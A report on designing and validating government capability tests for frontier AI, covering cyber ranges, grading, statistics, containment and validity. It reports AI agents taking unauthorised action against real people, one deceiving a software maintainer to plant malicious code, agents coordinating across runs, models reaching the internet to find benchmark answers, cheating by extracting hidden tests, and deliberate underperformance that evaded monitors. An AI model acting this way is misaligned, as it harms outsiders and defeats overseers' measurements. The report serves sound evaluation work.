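The case for writing tests in-house is strongest in cyber, because tests there expire fastest and the hardest ones need secret material. Contractors can still help build them, as SpecterOps did for Zero Energy. The American process draws on secret knowledge but has no outside check on the test. A second security-cleared body could try each new model on a sample of the tasks to see whether the threshold still separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

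Biology and chemistry are better suited to commissioning, since good specialists work outside government and some tests have lasted long enough to justify the wait. The contract should run for several years and include the next test from the start, so that the government doesn't go through another 14-month purchase each time a test saturates. At least two suppliers should work on each field. That costs more, but it reduces the risk that all the tests miss the same thing and gives officials a second opinion on the first supplier's work.

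The evidence favours borrowing tests for autonomy and AI research. METR's tasks took years to assemble and need many hours from skilled professionals, and a regulator would gain little from repeating this work. It would do better to spend its money on evaluators' access and on results for each task. It should still keep a few private tasks to check the borrowed scores.

When an incident reveals a new danger, governments need a test for it quickly. AISI, for example, simulated supply-chain attacks after an incident of its own. Two or three designers can write a rough first version while a supplier works on a better one. Their work would overlap with that of the specialists who write specifications, so the government doesn't need a separate team.

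A small country may not be able to afford even this. It could join a larger partner's programme and contribute staff, money or specialist expertise, as long as the agreement gives it the full results and a copy of the tests. The EU's wait for Mythos is a reason for member states not to depend on a single foreign partner, even a capable one.

A government that gets models only after release should probably spend its first money on earlier access, including the lawyers to secure it.

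## How to build a new capability test

A government faces the same design decisions, in roughly the same order, whether it writes a test itself or pays a contractor to write it. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, illustrates most of these decisions because AISI has published the test's design and the scores of successive models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). A model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

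### Stating the harm and finding the bottleneck

Designers should begin by writing down the harm and who would cause it. For The Last Ones, this statement might be that an attacker who has already got into a small, poorly defended company network uses an AI agent to take it over without expert help. The statement determines the test conditions, so the agent starts inside an undefended network and works without human direction.

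Existing tasks can make poor capability tests. AISI first adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing the monitoring that real attackers face. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, guided by models of how AI could cause harm.

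El Filali and Bedar cite a useful criterion from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench: whether a system that solved the test would make a person more productive. A regulator can ask whether such a system would help an attacker, since otherwise the score has little to do with the danger.

The designers then have to identify the ability that limits the attacker. In a network attack, the best models now struggle less with single skills, such as finding a weakness, than with carrying out dozens of dependent steps over many hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles but finished only three of its ten attempts at The Last Ones.

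The security company Irregular describes a similar gap in *CyScenarioBench*. Models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. This suggests that single-task tests overestimate the risk, since a model that can't connect the steps will look more dangerous than it is. Irregular, however, concludes that these tests underestimate the risk.

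A test can also stop a model before it reaches the skill being measured. AISI built a second range, Cooling Tower, to measure attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could not say whether it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A designer who wants to measure the industrial part should start some runs there.

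### Choosing a format

A test's format should depend on what limits the attacker. Questions are enough if the attacker mainly lacks knowledge. If the attacker lacks a practical skill, the test should give the model a task in which it can act. If the difficulty is keeping a long operation going, the test should use a simulated environment such as The Last Ones. A trial with human volunteers is the best choice when the danger depends on what people can do with the model's help, as in laboratory biology.

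*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes red-teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed script. AISI uses the results of its automated tests to decide where those experts should look. This order makes sense for a small team because automated tests are easy to repeat and experts have limited time.

Choosing the format that is easiest to score is a mistake. A multiple-choice exam on network security would be quick to write and mark, but it would have shown very little about whether Mythos Preview could finish a 32-step attack.

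### Writing the tasks

Writing a hard task takes someone who knows the field and can guess what will still be difficult for a model that has mastered the easier material. For its first published tests, AISI wrote ten private puzzles with experts to be certain that none was in the models' training data (AISI, 2024). For its network ranges, it also drew on the security company SpecterOps, which sells ready-made and custom ranges and quotes AISI's thanks in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

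The designers of a range must decide whether to plant a route to the goal. The Last Ones has a planted route, so AISI can count steps and be sure that a solution exists, but AISI learns mainly whether a model can find weaknesses that the designers put there. Zero Energy has no planted route, which is closer to real life, but nobody could be sure it was solvable until the Astra models succeeded. Before then, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure might have meant that the range was impossible.

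Unclear instructions can lead agents to cause real harm as well as lower their scores. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Some of them then took unauthorised action against real people. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards such behaviour, although some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. It is now adding checks that each task can be solved as intended. A cheap way to check this is to watch an expert who did not help design the task solve it from the written instructions.

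A test's realism is limited by what its designers can simulate. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy's builders had to switch off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well inside nested virtual machines. The network also had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, which most companies have. Some of these gaps make the test easier than reality and others make it harder, so designers should list them as they go.

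### Setting the difficulty

El Filali and Bedar recommend designing a new test so that frontier models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and they consider a test already obsolete if the top model scores 80% at launch. Press suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold.

Press's advice suits an author who wants a benchmark to last. A regulator also needs to see some models succeed, because a task that every model fails may be broken.

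One remedy is to include tasks of varying difficulty. Of the 70 narrow cyber tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit those with three to ten. Only eight require more than ten years. A new suite meant to track the best models should have a larger share of hard tasks.

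Partial credit is another remedy, and it worked well in The Last Ones, a test built around a 32-step attack. No model had finished the attack before April 2026, so counting only complete runs would have given every model a zero. When the score counted completed steps instead, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and weaker models scored much lower.

AISI had published its first results on the range by late March 2026. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three runs out of ten. By May, according to AISI, a newer version had finished six out of ten. The Last Ones had therefore served as a rule-out test for only a few weeks after publication. AISI warned in April that undefended environments would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

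The test was still useful for weaker models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from June, stalled at about step 11. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten in a joint British and American test.

A rough calculation could have predicted how short the life would be. On METR's scale, Opus 4.6 had even odds of completing a 12-hour task in February 2026, and that length was doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate a 20-hour task reaches even odds in a little over three months:

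4.5 × log₂(20 / 12) = 3.3 months

That calculation gives May, when Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten. METR's tasks are mostly software work and one correct estimate could be luck, but the method is worth using before anyone builds a range. A team that wants models to have even odds of completing its hardest tasks only after 14 months would need tasks that take a person about 100 hours.

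### Timing skilled people

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the figure used for human time. If experts would need 40 hours for The Last Ones instead of 20, the expected date would be one doubling later, or four and a half months. AISI estimated the 20 hours and did not measure it. AISI also has few timings for the six longest of its narrow tasks, where an error would matter most.

Teams tend to skip timing people on the tasks because it's expensive. Three specialists who each spend 20 hours on a range at $150 an hour would cost $9,000, roughly ten times the price of testing one model on it. A cheaper approach is to time people on some of the medium-length tasks, see how far off the experts' estimates were, and use that to correct the estimates for the longest tasks.

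METR's practice of giving people the same instructions and tools as the model is good, but the team should also record who gives up. Averaging only the successful times leaves out the slowest people and makes the task look shorter than it is. Failures can also reveal problems with the task, which is probably at fault when several competent people fail at the same point.

### Writing the grader

The safest grader is a program that checks for a fixed result. The solution to each of AISI's early puzzles was a fixed piece of text, so a computer could mark it without judgement. The Last Ones applies the same idea to a long attack. Its 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and graders credit a model for each milestone it reaches, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

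Some answers, such as laboratory plans, have no fixed form. Experts can grade them well but slowly. Language models can do it quickly, but their biases affect the grades. El Filali and Bedar describe the usual compromise, in which experts grade a sample and use it to calibrate the language model.

Partial credit needs careful interpretation because the 32 steps come in sequence and so are not separate measurements. A model that cannot do step 12 never reaches step 13, even if it could easily do every later step. AISI could not tell whether models stalled on the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long operation going. Starting some runs from a later milestone would help separate these explanations. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy, with one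 starting position outside the network and one inside.

### Deciding how many attempts to run

A model that fails ten times out of ten may still be able to do the task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

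For ten attempts, this gives 26%. An attacker with a 26% chance each time would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The table uses $85, which is what AISI paid for one run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $2,550 |
| 59 | 5% | $5,015 |
| 299 | 1% | $25,415 |

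A regulator that wants to rule out a 5% chance therefore needs about 60 attempts, which is affordable for one range and one model. These figures account only for luck. If the testers used a poor harness, 299 failures are weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

Small numbers of runs also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and a newer version in six of ten, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The step counts and the results on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved. GPT-5.5 finished two runs in ten according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI later reported three in ten, but that difference alone isn't evidence of a change in capability.

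For a suite of many tasks, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 400 tasks. When two models each attempt 100 tasks and score near 50%, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 14 points, so a ten-point lead may be due to chance.

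Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for writing new ones. AISI gives each model five attempts at 70 tasks, or 350 attempts. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error at a score of 50% would be 5.2 points. If a model got the same result on every attempt at a task, the repeats would add nothing and the margin would be 11.7 points. Most real suites fall in between.

### Containing the models under test

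Before testing a capable agent, the team needs a safe place to run it. The model usually runs on its developer's servers. When it issues a command, the harness executes the command in a sandbox and returns the result. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that this limits what the model can reach. The sandbox's connections to other systems matter as much as how well it is isolated.

AISI learned this in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the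 code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran, so staff caught the behaviour through general monitoring of the institute's systems.

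In OpenAI's incident the same month, models taking a cyber benchmark in an isolated environment, with some safeguards reduced, reached the internet. They then identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. OpenAI had meant to keep its models isolated and failed, whereas AISI had allowed the connection and misjudged what agents would do with it.

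Containment therefore protects the score as well as outsiders, because a model that can reach the internet may look for the answers. It also helps keep attempts independent, as the calculations in the table above assume. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same system. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment, with no channel to any other run.

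A test team can take most of its containment rules from AISI's account of what went wrong:

- Keep the internet off unless someone has justified in writing why a particular test needs it, and then allow only the connections it needs.
- Put the necessary tools in the sandbox beforehand, so that agents have less reason to fetch them.
- Monitor each run live, with the power to block an action or stop the run.
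- Tell the agent what is out of bounds, but build the limits as if it will ignore the instruction.
- Decide in advance who can halt every run and how they will notify anyone affected.

Mathur reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off throughout. This probably made the range a little harder than it would be for a real attacker, who could look things up. That drawback is worth accepting, and the designers can note it beside the result.

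### Access, computing and data

The team also needs secure access to the models. Testers often receive versions with the developer's safeguards switched off, so anyone who stole their login would get a more dangerous model than the public can use. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting such access securely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A test team can at least limit how many people have access and log everything they do.

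Tighter security should not be a reason to give testers even less access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that existing limits can already make results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Long tests make time limits harder to meet. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace on Zero Energy, 12 runs one after another would take about three weeks. A team with only a few days must do the runs at the same time. The developer then has to allow 12 simultaneous runs, and the team needs enough computers for 12 copies of the range. Ten simultaneous runs of The Last Ones require about 200 simulated machines. Some teams will find it cheaper to rent this capacity, and SpecterOps offers hosted ranges that customers can run in parallel.

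Data handling needs its own rules because the transcripts can be as sensitive as the tasks. The transcript of a successful run on a cyber range shows how to carry out an attack, and a good answer in a biology test may be too dangerous to publish. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the tasks pass through those servers. The contract should bar the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, because otherwise the test will no longer be held out after its first use.

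### Piloting with a strong set-up

A pilot with the best available models should show whether the test is too easy, too hard or broken. The models need a large token budget, or almost any task will look difficult. On The Last Ones, where a run can use up to 100 million tokens, the harness condenses the model's earlier work so that the model can continue. The models should also have the tools a human professional would use. AISI built a special harness to provide these tools for its harder puzzles in 2024.

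Testers need to account for refusals at this stage. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times.

The pilot should include models from several developers. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy when it published the results in December 2026, and planned to test other companies' models later. Any of those models could reveal a weakness in the range that the Astra models did not.

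Reading transcripts is slow, but El Filali and Bedar call sorting failures by cause the most important activity in evaluation. They also advise starting early with a small, imperfect suite. A team that writes ten tasks and spends a week reading transcripts will find most of the unclear instructions and faulty graders before it writes the other 90. It can then check more formally whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

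### What it costs

AISI has published the cost of running its cyber tests. The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that the models being compared solved every time, so harder tasks may cost more. The prices for the two open-weight models are estimates.

| Model | One narrow cyber task | One run of The Last Ones, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
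| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

Running all 70 narrow tasks on Opus 4.6 would cost about $1,060, at $15.17 each, and ten runs of The Last Ones would cost another $850. Zero Energy costs more, but the amount is still modest. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, and the model's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

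Marius Hobbhahn's point that building a test costs far more than running it seems to hold for AISI too. AISI wrote in 2024 that its evaluation suites had taken "thousands of hours". If that meant 5,000 hours at $140 an hour, the suites cost about $700,000. Four people working full time on Zero Energy for its five months, at $250,000 a year each, would have cost about $420,000. Both figures rest on assumed staffing, but even if they are several times too high, a regulator saves very little by cutting back on test runs.

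### Writing it down

A result is useful later only if someone can tell exactly what the testers did. AISI sets a good example by publishing Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute cyber time horizon with the success rate, the token limit and the kind of task the figure applies to. Without those conditions, a reader could easily mistake 16 minutes for a general limit on the model's ability.

The record should identify the exact version of the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had at least two, and AISI found the newer one clearly stronger. According to Epoch AI, people disagreed over whether the model's hacking ability was exaggerated partly because some were discussing results from the earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The record should also include the harness, the token limit, the safeguards that were off, and any fault discovered afterwards, such as the router error in Zero Energy.

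Designers should also write down how long they expect the test to last. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. If a recorded forecast turns out wrong, the team can use the error to judge how much harder to make the next range and how early to start building it.

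## How to check that a new test measures what it claims

A team can follow all these design steps and still produce a score that people misread. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. If a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, that score alone doesn't show that it can't break into a small company's network. To support that conclusion, the tasks have to resemble the attack, the marking has to be right, and the model has to have performed as well as it can.

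*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* takes the idea of validity from psychology, where researchers use tests to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ability. A test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. For example, a set of programming puzzles may rank models correctly but poorly predict whether any of them could do a programmer's job.

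A regulator also needs to know whether a fault in the test raises or lowers scores. Faults that lower scores make a dangerous model look safe, while faults that raise them cause false alarms. New tests usually have both kinds.

### Faulty tasks and graders

SWE-bench Verified came from a careful check of an earlier test, SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a real software bug to fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 were kept. Even so, an audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. These were the problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

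In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so scores could rise by only about three points, although there seemed to be room for 19.

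Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. On problems like these, the benchmark mostly measured what a model remembered.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of those to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be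 higher, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged.

If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were taking solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

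Tests with fixed answers can also contain errors. When Epoch AI launched its mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviewers had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

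If the two error rates are comparable, the 2024 reviewers caught about one fault in eight. The rates may not be comparable, since Epoch added problems after that review. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting the set raised all models' scores but left the rankings much the same. So the uncorrected test was still fairly good for deciding which model was better at mathematics, but much worse for identifying what a model couldn't do.

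A task may be faulty if strong models always fail it but solve similar ones that look harder, or if models from several developers agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. Reviewers can watch an outside expert attempt the task and use strong models to look for faults that people then confirm. They should examine passes as well as failures. OpenAI chose 138 SWE-bench Verified problems to audit because a model often failed them, so the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient.

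### One model with two scores

Sound tasks can still produce very different scores in different harnesses, the software that runs a model through a test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

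| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard harness it did better with no reasoning effort than with low, and nearly as well as with medium. Those scores may depend as much on how well the model takes notes as on how well it solves puzzles.

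ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator assessing whether a model is dangerous should rely on the higher score, since an attacker can use those features too. To compare two models, it needs scores from the same harness.

People easily confuse gains from the harness with gains from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

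### Weak elicitation

OpenAI had been puzzled by the 7.8%, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. Its staff read the transcripts and saw the model working out each puzzle afresh before every move. The harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after each action and dropping the oldest messages once the history grew too long. After OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

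ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use one for a ranking, but a score of 13.3% under that set-up doesn't show that the model couldn't learn the games.

A low score suggests weak elicitation when it is inconsistent with the model's performance elsewhere, or when transcripts show the model forgetting things, running out of tokens or getting the answer format wrong. Testers can also include a few tasks similar to ones the model is known to solve. If it fails those, the problem is in the set-up.

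Asking the developer for its recommended settings helps, as long as testers account for the developer's incentives. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find the settings that raised its score on a famous puzzle benchmark. On a test of whether its model can help build a weapon, a developer would rather see a low score and has less reason to look for a better set-up. Testers therefore need their own time and budget for elicitation on the tests that matter most to a regulator.

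### Successes that come from cheating

METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) published a separate estimate for each way of scoring those attempts.

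| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A small example explains the spread. Suppose a model faces ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on the other six. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the testers discard those attempts. The 30% is accurate only if the model could not have solved any of the six honestly, and the 90% only if it could have solved them all. The 75% is based on only four tasks, and discarding attempts does the most harm when the model cheats on the hardest tasks. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way.

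Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the model's result under the usual rule, 11.3 hours, is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

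Testers can find cheating by reading successful transcripts and checking which files the model opened. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Clearer rules may help too, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. If there is no time to rerun the tasks, testers should report the score all three ways. If the regulator's decision would depend on which score it used, the test result is not enough to base the decision on.

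How to interpret cheating depends on the ability being tested. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the programming. But in a test of hacking ability, getting into files that the testers meant to keep hidden is close to the skill being tested, and recording that simply as a failure would be a mistake.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

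Those figures show what models can tell when asked, but how often they raise the matter unasked varies considerably. Li and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of one set of behaviour tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Both counts include only what the models wrote down, so they may be too low.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently. But when several teams altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, models' safety-related behaviour changed.

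Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable to a model that recognises it is being tested, because it can behave well while someone is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In a capability test, a model that recognises the test could hold back or use that knowledge to cheat, so its score could be too low or too high. Holding back is harder to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra holds back unprompted.

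Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one obviously a test and the other resembling ordinary work. A large gap between the scores is a warning sign. Unusually low scores on dangerous subjects are another if the model does well on harmless ones that need the same skills, although refusals can produce the same pattern. Regulators shouldn't yet set a numerical limit for test awareness, because the measure has validity problems of its own. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in their ratings of real conversations came from which model had written them, and every model they asked rated those written by Claude models as more like real use.

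### What haste does to these checks

These checks take time, and a regulator that renews its tests quickly has less time for them. If it leaves checking until something looks wrong, it may find the faults just as the test expires. The corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, was in use for only about three of the test's 14 useful months, and OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro after the best score had passed 80%.

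Checking a test suite of the size a regulator would use takes weeks. If five reviewers each spend two hours on each of 100 tasks, the work takes 1,000 hours. Ten reviewers sharing that work could finish in less than a month, at a cost of $150,000 if they earn $150 an hour. One month is 7% of the life of a test that lasts 14 months and 17% of one that lasts six, so the delay matters most in fields such as cyber, where tests expire fastest. Reviewers can save some of that time by checking each batch of tasks while the writers work on the next. They can also have models screen the tasks first, as OpenAI did, though they should still read a sample of those that pass.

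Developers make mistakes under time pressure too. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after the model's release because it had misconfigured the earlier run. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who noted that the system card didn't give the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the margin of error.

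A new test can be useful before the checks are finished. A pass can justify a closer look at the model, because someone can read the transcript and quickly see whether the success was real. A failure should not yet count as evidence, since an overly strict grader, a wrong answer key or a poor harness could have caused it. Some developers will face questions because of a lax grader, but that does much less harm than clearing a dangerous model because of a broken test.

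### Replication and reviewers with access to every answer

A second team that runs the same test can catch errors in the set-up. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did this before publishing its own coding results. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the team reproduced OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 and, in the process, found and fixed several problems in the testing software.

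But OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in that same benchmark were broken. Two teams can agree on a score and both be wrong about what it means, so replication can't replace reviewing the tasks.

Reviewers can learn more from results for each task, including its wording, the test conditions, the model's full response and the mark, than from a total score. They can check whether stronger models pass each task more often than weaker ones. A task that weak models pass and strong ones fail is probably faulty or rewards something other than the intended ability. Reviewers can also check whether scores on the tasks rise and fall together, as they would if the tasks measured one ability. If the tasks form two groups whose scores vary separately, a single total is misleading.

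For tests of dangerous abilities, a regulator should give this material to a few trusted reviewers under a duty of confidence instead of publishing it. The test's owner should have to respond to their findings. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an auditor checked the whole benchmark, judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, who did not reply.

Reviewers also need to be free to publish. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns against treating the exercise as formal oversight. Its reason is that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A regulator could remove that power by law.

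### A minimum standard before a score has legal effect

Present rules require tests without saying when a test is good enough. According to El Filali and Bedar, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and NIST's risk framework asks for documented test sets and metrics, but neither defines a sufficient evaluation. They see a good reason for this, which is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. A standard for checking tests would last longer, because it would name the checks and leave the choice of test open. Before a score can block a release or clear a model, it could require the following:

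- People who did not write the tasks review a random sample, and the owner reports how many were faulty.
- Testers read a sample of the model's passes and failures and record the cause of each.
- Testers run the model in the developer's recommended harness and in one of their own, and report both scores.
- Testers report the score with suspected cheating counted as failure, as success and not at all.
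- Testers give some tasks in both a test-like and a realistic form and report any gap.
- A team with no stake in the result reruns part of the test.

Reviewers can miss faults, so their review of the sample also needs checking. Finding no faults in a sample of 59 tasks would normally suggest that fewer than 5% of all tasks are faulty. But if 42% were faulty and reviewers caught one fault in eight, as may have happened with FrontierMath, they would find about three faulty tasks in 59 and report that the test was sound. The owner can guard against this by secretly adding some tasks with known faults to the sample. If reviewers miss half of those, the real fault rate is probably about double the one they report.

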